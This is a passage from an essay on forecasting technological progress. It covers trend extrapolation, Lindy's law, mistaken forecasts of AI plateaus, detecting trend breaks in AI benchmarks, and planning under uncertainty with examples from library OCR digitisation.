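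None of these success rates measures how often forecasters missed a sudden jump, because the researchers scored only predictions that somebody had made. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this as a serious limitation. A 1935 list of likely improvements to TNT could have scored perfectly while leaving out nuclear weapons.

### Signs to check beforehand

A forecaster can still check several things before relying on a trend. The evidence for these checks comes mostly from cases whose outcomes were already known, so the checks can raise or lower confidence in a trend but cannot establish for certain which kind it is.

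The length and regularity of the record are the easiest to check. If yearly shocks are independent, the standard error of the estimated drift is K/√m, where K is the volatility and m the number of yearly changes. For solar modules in 2013, this was 0.15/√33, or 0.026, so the drift of −0.10 was almost four standard errors from zero. With only five changes, it would have been 1.5 standard errors, and the apparent trend could easily have been luck. To put the drift two standard errors from zero takes

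m = (2K/μ)²

changes, which is nine for solar modules. Technologies with the same drift but a third of the volatility would need only one, although nobody can estimate volatility from a single change.

The number of independent groups producing the progress also matters. Albright describes a loop in which falling costs let more people experiment with a technology, and their contributions keep the trend going. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) cites an older explanation, that competitors keep responding to each other's advances. Tesseract and computer Go show the risk of having few contributors, since one company's decision to leave or enter the field changed the pace. A forecaster can look up who set the last ten records. If one laboratory set most of them, its budget matters as much to the forecast as the past trend does.

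A metric close to what users want is a safer guide than one that is merely easy to measure. Grace warns that measurable qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. It is easier, for instance, to measure how well a program recognises speech in one setting than the range of settings in which it works. In AI Impacts' data, product features also jumped far more often than measures of performance.

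If the metric is approaching a threshold, the time left is easy to estimate. Suppose a library will stop employing proofreaders when its OCR program makes one error per thousand characters, and the program now makes five. If errors fall by a fraction r each year, the wait is

log 5 / −log(1 − r) years.

This gives about 6.5 years at 22 per cent a year, 5 years at 27.5 per cent and 10 years at 15 per cent. The proofreaders could therefore lose their jobs at any time between year 5 and year 10, even though the error rate falls smoothly throughout.

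A faster-improving rival will not appear on the old technology's chart until it overtakes the old technology. According to Sood and colleagues' figures, LEDs improved by about 9 per cent a year and incandescent lamps by about half a per cent. At those rates, an LED with a quarter of the lamp's efficiency would catch up in roughly 17 years, which someone who plotted both could predict. If the rival also lacked something essential, as rockets lacked range, its eventual entry would produce a jump instead of a change in growth rate.

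Forecasters can use physical limits to predict the opposite problem, a trend that is about to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. A good engineer could have worked out the last engine's limit, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a better one. But a limit on one method matters only if no replacement is ready. Gordon Moore expected progress in chips to slow, but replacement methods kept it going. A supposed limit can also be wrong, as the 30 kelvin ceiling on superconductivity was.

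These checks would have helped in some past cases and misled in others. A forecaster using them in 1945 would have identified rockets as a threat to the Atlantic speed trend, and one in 1995 would have had reason not to extrapolate from a single year of OCR results. But in 1935 a forecaster would have wrongly trusted the explosives trend, because the record was long, many chemists had contributed, the metric closely matched the purpose and there was no known rival. A forecaster can look for technologies that already exist in a weaker form, but has little chance of spotting one that depends on undiscovered physics.

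### How long a trend should last

When a forecaster knows nothing about a trend except its age, there is a simple rule for how long to expect it to continue, often called Lindy's law. Suppose the trend will last L years in total, and someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is T years old. The fraction T/L is then equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least x more years if L is at least T + x, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + x). The probability is therefore

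P(at least x more years) = T/(T + x).

A trend has an even chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted. Astral Codex Ten applies this rule to the rapid scaling of AI, which it dates from 2019. In 2026 that trend was seven years old, so it had a 7/9, or 78 per cent, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22 per cent chance of ending sooner.

It states that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because the rule gives the trend a substantial chance of lasting extremely long. The 95 per cent range for the time remaining runs from about nine weeks to 273 years, which is too wide for most plans.

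The answer also depends heavily on when the trend began. Astral Codex Ten mentions 2017 as another possible starting point, which lowers the chance of an end within two years to 18 per cent. If a new trend began with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem step by step before answering, it is about two years old and the chance is 50 per cent. Any change of shape ends the trend, so all three figures include the possibility that progress speeds up and should not be read as the probability of a plateau.

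The rule fails when people know something about the process. A 90-year-old man does not have an even chance of reaching 180, because human lifespans have a typical length. An epidemic must slow as it runs out of people to infect, however long it has been growing. Astral Codex Ten accepts this and recommends the rule only when people are really ignorant about the process.

It also fails if the moment of observation is not random. Investors often notice a technology after a spell of unusually fast growth, and critics start asking when it will end once they see signs of trouble. In both cases the trend's age is a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

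For old trends, the rule is mainly useful for preventing overconfidence. Chemical explosives had been improving slowly for about a thousand years by 1935, so the rule gives a chance of 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent, that the trend would end within a decade. That is low, but a planner could reasonably act on it, whereas the random-walk model gave an advance as large as nuclear weapons practically no chance. The rule does not estimate how large the change will be.

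### Forecasts of a plateau

In 2012 some specialists thought that progress in important parts of AI was levelling off. Davis (2012) argued in *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* that software for vision and language was far below human ability. Grace quotes him as saying that the best programs tended to reach a plateau well below human performance and then improve extremely slowly. She also cites Roger Moore, a speech researcher, who thought that error rates in transcribing conversation were approaching a floor of 20 to 50 per cent.

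Davis explained the pattern in an email. An almost trivial method often does quite well. For example, linking a pronoun to the most recent possible noun is right 75 or 80 per cent of the time. A moderate amount of work brings a clear improvement, and a huge effort with large amounts of data brings a little more. After that, researchers struggle for tiny gains. He gave the example of programs that extract facts from news stories. Their accuracy, he said, went from about 40 per cent in 1979 to the mid-60s some 35 years later, though he warned that the two figures were not comparable.

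Davis wrote his article in May 2012. That October, Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15 per cent, while the other teams were at about 25, according to an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that Grace reproduces. Davis acknowledged Hinton's success as a startling exception. LeCun attributed it to running an established kind of neural network very efficiently on graphics processors. Computer vision could still improve, even though the older methods may well have been near their limits.

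The forecast for language failed too. By 2025, question answering, reading comprehension and programming were prominent abilities of AI systems. For speech, BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall* says deep learning has let services such as Apple's Siri outperform people on many basic tasks. That claim is too vague to compare with Moore's error rates. The article also reports renewed warnings that research was slowing down.

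Moore's own earlier work contained a reason for doubt. Grace cites his 2003 extrapolations, which suggested that errors in transcribing broadcast news would reach zero after between 600,000 and 10 million hours of training speech. Zero is not a realistic figure, but an error rate that levels off over time may still be falling steadily as data increase. In that case, progress has slowed because people are adding data too slowly, and it can pick up again when they add it faster.

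A plateau can also come from the choice of scale. When a translation program's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its error rate halves. Grace notes that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

The economist Robin Hanson asked AI specialists how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years. Many of the replies in Overcoming Bias' *AI Progress Estimate* were 5 or 10 per cent. At that pace, reaching human ability would take another 180 to 380 years. Several people also reported a slowdown. In 2015, however, one specialist said progress had sped up in the previous two or three years, and later events suggest that this was the more useful observation.

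Astral Codex Ten lists other plateaus that did not happen when predicted. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and a series of energy outlooks predicted the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, a business school, predicted a slowdown in AI progress by fitting curves to measurements from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete. The next model was well above the team's curve.

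These examples show that people often predict a plateau too early, but they don't establish the rate, because the essay collects failed predictions. A 1967 forecast that progress in transport was about to slow would have been accurate. People also often expect progress too soon. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected a machine with average human intelligence within a decade.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

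Writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, Ege Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it cannot do, he thinks forecasters should ask what a solution would require. When programs score near zero, forecasters have almost nothing to extrapolate from, and a straight line through the scores may put success decades or centuries away.

Erdil's main evidence is a series of forecasts that treated the AI of their day as a guide to future AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, but deep learning then made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. A 2016 table by the researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil expects the next decade to bring equally unfamiliar abilities.

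He illustrates the alternative with a calculation about human-level AI. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning what an adult knows takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI training runs had already used more than that. On this view, developers still lacked a learning method as good as the brain's.

Evolution found such a method, and Erdil estimates that it had at most 10⁴⁵ operations available. He estimates that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total, and expects this to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He assumes that each tenfold increase up to 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Starting from 10³⁰, a thousandfold growth covers three of the fifteen remaining tenfold increases, which gives a probability of 20 per cent. He halves this to 10 per cent to allow for errors in the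 model, but thinks the true figure is higher because developers could make up for a worse method with more computing power.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10³⁶ operations were certain to be enough, the same reasoning would give 50 per cent before any adjustment. Nobody has measured how hard it is to find a good learning method, whereas Frisch and Peierls knew how much energy a splitting nucleus releases. Erdil's calculation is therefore stronger evidence that human-level AI by 2030 is possible than it is for any particular probability.

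His advice fits the results of Fye and colleagues fairly well, since experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods at predicting when. For OCR, it suggests extrapolating errors on clean print but thinking about the task itself for a new kind of document, since a program that has never read a table, for example, provides no trend to extrapolate for tables.

### Detecting a break after it happens

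A trend can change years before anyone can be sure that it has. Suppose a forecaster compares the average yearly change before and after a possible break, with m₁ changes before it and m₂ after. If the shocks are independent, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

K × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂).

European solar prices show how slowly evidence of a break in trend builds up. From 2013 to 2025 their logarithm fell by about 0.20 a year, twice the earlier rate. With a volatility of 0.15, 33 earlier annual changes and 12 later ones, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is 0.05. The difference of 0.10 is therefore about two standard errors, which is borderline. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and allowing for this raises the standard error to about 0.07. The difference is then only 1.4 standard errors, so even twelve years at double the earlier rate would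 not establish a break.

AI researchers have less time but more frequent measurements. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: Epoch's own Capabilities Index, METR's measure of task length, and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, based on unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed none.

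The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each series, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. They tested the curves with hindcasts, starting with only the early data and adding one observation at a time. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in predicting the six months after the data used in each hindcast.

Across the three accelerating measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed both a one-time jump in level and growth two to three times as fast as other models. Several steadily steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures. Epoch AI therefore concludes that progress sped up, but cannot say exactly how fast it now is.

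The first predictions in each series rested on as few as four or five data points. To see how much the ranking of curves depended on any single model, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time and checked whether a different curve then ranked first. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these checks. The checks show how fragile a ranking is, but Epoch AI does not claim they are a formal statistical test.

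The three positive results are not independent, because all three measures lean towards mathematics and programming and include the same models. The people who separated reasoning models from other models also already knew that reasoning models had done well, so the test cannot entirely rule out hindsight. The negative result is weak too, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

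joelbkr, in *Straight lines on graphs*, doubts that better training caused a general acceleration. He works on METR's measurements and estimates that they contain only about 20 effective data points, too few to distinguish a break reliably from luck, though he accepts that luck becomes less plausible as more results arrive. He also suspects that the tests have come to resemble the tasks on which companies train their models, because both need answers that a computer can check cheaply. The gains would then be real but narrower than they appear.

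More results from the same tests would help to rule out luck, but not this second explanation. To help rule that out, researchers would need long series of measurements on work whose quality is hard to check automatically, such as writing, with enough data from before 2024 to show the old rate.

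## Planning for steady trends and for jumps

Planners usually have to commit money before anyone can tell whether a trend has broken. If the trend has been steady, they can set a date for the plan and work out what they would gain by waiting. Nobody can predict when a jump will come, so a plan for one has to make sense whether it comes next year or never.

### Setting a date with a margin

Suppose that in 2013 a city wanted to put solar panels on its schools once modules cost half as much. At the drift of −0.10 that Farmer and Lafond estimated, the median forecast reaches half price after

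ln 2 / 0.10 ≈ 7 years.

This gives only an even chance that the price will have halved by then. With their error formula, including the correction for autocorrelation, the chance reaches 90 per cent only after about 24 years.

The date to use depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the city could postpone the work, it could plan for 2020. If it had to sign a contract years ahead and could afford it only at the lower price, it would need a much later date or a way out of the contract. A late date can also be far too cautious, as a budget based on 2037 would have been, because modules delivered in Europe were about 90 per cent cheaper by 2025.

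### When waiting finishes the job sooner

Some jobs finish sooner if people put off starting them. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a light-hearted paper from an observatory in Arizona, worked out when this is true of long calculations. They assumed a fixed budget that buys one computer, and that the speed available at that price doubles every d months. If a job would take W months on a computer bought today, someone who waits s months before buying finishes after

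T(s) = s + W · 2^(−s/d)

months. Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term and cuts the second by a fraction ln 2/d, which is 3.9 per cent when d is 18. Waiting therefore pays as long as 3.9 per cent of the running time is more than a month, or in general as long as the running time exceeds

d / ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

A job that would take less than 26 months today should start at once. For a longer one, the best moment to buy is when the running time has fallen to 26 months. Setting the derivative of T(s) to zero gives the same answer as a formula:

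s* = (d / ln 2) · ln(W ln 2 / d).

| Running time today (months) | Best wait | Total time | Time saved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 26 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| 40 | 11 | 37 | 3 |
| 60 | 22 | 48 | 12 |
| 120 | 40 | 66 | 54 |

The exact length of the wait matters little. For the 60-month job, buying after 12 months instead of 22 brings the total time, including the wait, to 50 months, and buying after 30 brings it to 49. Someone who waited 52 months would still finish no later than someone who started at once.

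An error in the doubling time matters more. If speed doubles every 36 months, the threshold rises to 52 months and the best possible wait saves less than a month on the 60-month job. Someone who waited 22 months because they expected faster progress would finish after 61 months, or after 82 if computers had stopped improving.

For a while the assumption held up well. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites the 26-month rule, reports that processor speeds quadrupled soon after a specially built parallel computer was completed, so 16 new processors could match the whole machine. But Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) dates the beginning of the end of easy improvements to the turn of the millennium, just after Gottbrath and colleagues wrote. *Simulations* (2012) includes a version of the rule under the heading "When not to compute" and warns that Moore's law is an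 extrapolation and will fail at some point.

The rule also assumes that a half-finished calculation is worthless and that nobody can move it to a faster computer. If the astronomer could afford two computers, she would do better to start the 60-month job today and transfer it after about 23 months. The job would finish about 38 months from now, ten months sooner than if she waited the optimal time before starting.

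### Scanning now and reading again later

Digitising a library is more like the job that can move to a new computer. Readers can use each page as soon as it is searchable, so they lose a year of use for every year the library waits. The library can also separate scanning from OCR. Scanning is slow and hard to repeat because someone has to handle every sheet of paper, but OCR needs only the stored image and can run again whenever a better program appears.

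The MIT Technology Review writer who had been surprised by a correctly read headline planned to scan a basement full of paper. Each file kept the page image in case of a tax audit, along with the recognised text, which made the page searchable. The writer expected OCR to improve within a few years by using models of grammar, and noted that the files could then be reprocessed. The article, apparently from 2004, ends with the writer hoping to be nearly paperless by 2005. That date depended only on how fast one person could feed paper into a scanner, so the plan did not need a forecast of when better OCR would arrive.

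The National Library of Luxembourg did the same on a much larger scale. When it began digitising old newspapers in 2005, its staff already knew that OCR was poor on historical type, according to Maurer, who works there. The library hired companies to scan the pages and mark out the articles, and checked that work thoroughly. It did not check the recognised text, because it expected to improve it automatically later.

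The library took longer to get better text than a published trend in error rates would have suggested. Schneider, Maurer and Marschall (2023), in *Nautilus*, write that a pilot project with Tesseract, reported in 2017, gave slightly worse results overall than the original OCR. The library started again in 2020. It paid for accurate transcriptions of 6,723 blocks of text and used them to train and test a new program called Nautilus. The transcription took five months, including preparation.

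Running the program was the quick part. One computer with eight processor cores and a graphics processor handled 475,000 pages in nearly 15 days, or less than three seconds a page. The program first predicted the quality of each block's existing text, then reprocessed only the blocks that seemed to fall below about 95 per cent accuracy. These held 23 per cent of the 175 million lines. Afterwards, 70 per cent of the reprocessed lines passed the threshold, a gain of about 28 million lines. Schneider and colleagues do not report the financial cost.

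The 28 million is an estimate from the library's own quality-prediction software, because nobody has transcribed the whole collection. Two other checks support it. In the reprocessed lines, the share of words found in a dictionary rose by 15 percentage points. On the transcribed samples, Nautilus had a character error rate of 3.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for a newer version of Tesseract. The gains were largest for older newspapers, partly because the companies had often used the wrong OCR program for Fraktur.

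Other national libraries have found that checking the results can be a large part of the cost. KB Lab (2018), part of the Dutch national library, says it sampled only 2,000 newspaper pages, 0.17 per cent of the total, because accurate transcriptions are expensive and the money could pay for more digitisation. Finland's national library found its commercial program too expensive to reuse on Fraktur and switched to Tesseract, which is free. Kettunen and Koistinen, in *Open Source Tesseract in Re-OCR of Finnish Fraktur*, judged the results on a sample of 500,000 words.

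A library must also decide how often to run OCR again. Suppose a page has 100 errors and new programs make 22 per cent fewer each year, as they did on printed lines between 2013 and 2020. Reprocessing the page after one year would remove 22 errors, after five years 71 and after ten years 92. Each run costs about the same, so yearly runs would be poor value. But in Luxembourg's pilot, reprocessing after more than a decade removed no errors, so it makes sense to test each new program on a transcribed sample and reprocess the collection only when the gain is large.

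### From a base rate to a planning probability

A jump could make any of these schedules obsolete, but a base rate does not say when. In AI Impacts' data, the average chance of a large robust discontinuity was 0.1 per cent per trend per year. If that chance is constant, next year is as likely as any other year. If r is the yearly rate, the chance of at least one jump among n independent trends over T years is

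P = 1 − (1 − r)^(nT).

| Trends | 10 years at 0.1% | 20 years at 0.1% | 20 years at 0.02% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 39% | 63% | 18% |

A company that depends on one technology can reasonably treat a large jump as unlikely, but a government that depends on 50 technologies should expect a large jump in one of them within a generation or so, without knowing which.

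These probabilities are rough. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to have jumped, so 0.1 per cent is closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate. The last column uses the lower rate that comes from pooling all the years. The estimate also rests on only ten events, so the true rate could be half or twice as large, which would put the 63 per cent anywhere from about 40 to 85.

The trends are not independent either. AI Impacts counts 14 large robust discontinuities caused by only ten events. The nonstop Atlantic flight of 1919, for instance, set records for carrying passengers and for delivering weapons. If a government's 50 trends overlapped to the same degree, the chance of at least one jump in 20 years would fall from 63 to about 51 per cent, but any jump would be more likely to upset several plans at once.

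### Hedges and commitments that can be undone

A hedge is a smaller investment that keeps its value if the main plan fails. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) uses Kodak as an example of a company that needed one. Digital photography devastated Kodak's film and photo-finishing business and forced it to find a new way to make money. The council's committee thought camera phones might soon force it to change again, as people put photographs online instead of printing them. A film company that also owns part of a digital business loses less when customers switch to digital, although it earns less from film in the meantime.

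Storing page images is a cheap way to guard against OCR errors, because a library can process the images again when OCR improves, whether steadily or suddenly. Luxembourg's 475,000 pages take up 10 terabytes, or about 21 megabytes each. However, the images are useful only if staff can access them. KB Lab's *Newspaper OCR quality* (2020) explains that the Dutch library had to use the smaller images from its website for its tests because the master copies were hard to access.

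Planners can also make commitments that are easy to undo. When Luxembourg's first attempt with Tesseract produced worse text than the library already had, the library lost only the cost of a pilot. Nautilus keeps the old text wherever it predicts too little improvement. Schneider and Maurer (2021), in *Rerunning OCR*, write that choosing blocks of text this way saves computing, reduces the risk of making good text worse and makes the improvement easier to quantify.

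A commitment such as the *Great Eastern* is much harder to undo, because nobody can turn one enormous ship into several ordinary ones. Throwing away paper after scanning it is also irreversible. If a fold hides a word in the scan, no later program can recover that word, so a library that plans to discard its originals should spend more on scanning.

### Warning signs tied to actions

The US Defense Intelligence Agency helped commission the National Research Council's two reports because it wanted fewer technological surprises. In the first report, the council's committee argues that forecasts, even inaccurate ones, are valuable mainly because they give decision makers more time to react. It also warns that forecasters who rely only on historical data will overestimate gradual progress.

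*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (National Research Council, 2010) defines two kinds of warning. A signal is any relevant piece of evidence, such as a large order by Apple for a new type of touch screen. A signpost is a possible future event that is important enough to require a decision and clear enough that reasonable people would agree on whether it had happened. For example, a battery pack costing less than 100 dollars per kilowatt-hour would be a signpost for a carmaker that has already decided what to do when that happens, but "batteries are getting much better" is too vague to be one. The report suggests watching petrol prices and battery costs in this way to anticipate a change in how cars are powered.

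A trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. In one of the committee's examples, video tapes led DVDs by nine to one in home viewing, and less than five years later the ratio had reversed. If the change followed an S-curve over five years, a tape manufacturer that needed three years to switch had to start when DVDs had only about 7 per cent of the market in order to finish before they reached half. Its own sales would not yet have shown the change clearly.

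The quality threshold in Luxembourg routinely triggers a new run of OCR on any block with a predicted accuracy below 95 per cent. Responses to warnings about jumps are seldom prepared in advance. The British committee that followed up the Frisch–Peierls memorandum of March 1940, for instance, did not report until 1941. A government that had already decided what to do if physicists found a way to sustain a chain reaction might have saved some of that time, though in 1935 few people would have thought such planning worthwhile.

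### Testing a plan against several futures

A scenario is an imagined sequence of events that planners use to test a plan. The council's committee recommends considering several scenarios instead of preparing for only the most likely one. In the library's case, suppose a page starts with 100 errors, and the library considers three possible courses for OCR over the next ten years.

| Plan | OCR errors fall 22% a year | No progress | A jump removes 99% of errors |
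|---|---|---|---|
| Scan now, keep images, run OCR again in year 10 | 100 errors, then 8 | 100 errors throughout | 100 errors, then 1 |
| Wait ten years, then scan | No text, then 8 errors | No text, then 100 errors | No text, then 1 error |
| Scan now, keep only the text | 100 errors throughout | 100 errors throughout | 100 errors throughout |

Scanning now and keeping the images gives readers text at least as good as the other plans in every column. The library therefore does not need to know which future is most likely, only whether the benefit is worth the cost of storage and a second run. Many decisions are harder because the best plan for one scenario is the worst for another.

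Planners can also work backwards from a scenario to the events that would have to come first, a method the committee calls backcasting. Its first report describes the intercontinental missile as a combination of a rocket motor, a nuclear warhead and a guidance system, and says that guidance made the weapon effective. A planner in 1946 who imagined such a missile could have drawn signposts from these parts, such as a test flight of 1,000 kilometres or a guided landing within a few kilometres of a target. Each would have shown that the jump was closer, even though the record of Atlantic crossings had not changed.

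There is little evidence on how well such systems work. The committee examined X2, a forecasting system developed for its sponsors in 2007, and found that it had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis. The advice to use signposts and scenarios therefore rests mainly on the judgement of experienced forecasters, and none of these reports compares organisations that followed it with similar ones that did not.

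### What preparation is worth

Most preparations for a particular jump will be wasted. An organisation that had prepared for everything on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list would have spent money on human hibernation and on mining with nuclear explosives.

The most a company should spend each year on preparing for a jump is the loss that preparation would prevent, multiplied by the yearly chance of the jump. Suppose a large jump in one technology would cost a company 60 million dollars, and preparing for it would halve the loss, saving 30 million. If the chance of the jump is 0.1 per cent a year, preparation is worth at most 30,000 dollars a year, which would not pay one engineer in most rich countries. If the chance is 0.02 per cent, it is worth at most 6,000 dollars a year.

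The limit is much higher for preparations that help with many jumps. If the company depended on 50 technologies with the same risk, a cash reserve or short leases that halved the loss from a jump in any of them would be worth up to 1.5 million dollars a year, or 300,000 dollars at the lower rate. Since nobody knows which technology will jump, general flexibility is usually a better use of money than 50 separate plans.

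Warning signs make specific preparation more affordable, because the company pays for it only after a warning. Suppose a sign appears before nine jumps out of ten, but also gives a false alarm once a century in each technology. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent a year, about one warning in twelve is real. With 30 million dollars at stake, the company could still justify spending up to 2.5 million on each warning, or about half a million at the lower base rate. But eleven false alarms for every real one would frustrate most managers, and a company that stopped responding would lose the benefit.

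Delaying preparation is safest when a technology takes a long time to have its effect. The committee notes that the foundations of the Internet date from the 1960s, but it opened to commercial use almost three decades later. A company that began preparing only when the first web browsers appeared would have wasted little and could still have been early. There was much less time to prepare for nuclear weapons, because the first bomb came less than seven years after the discovery that uranium nuclei split, and for most of that period the work was secret.
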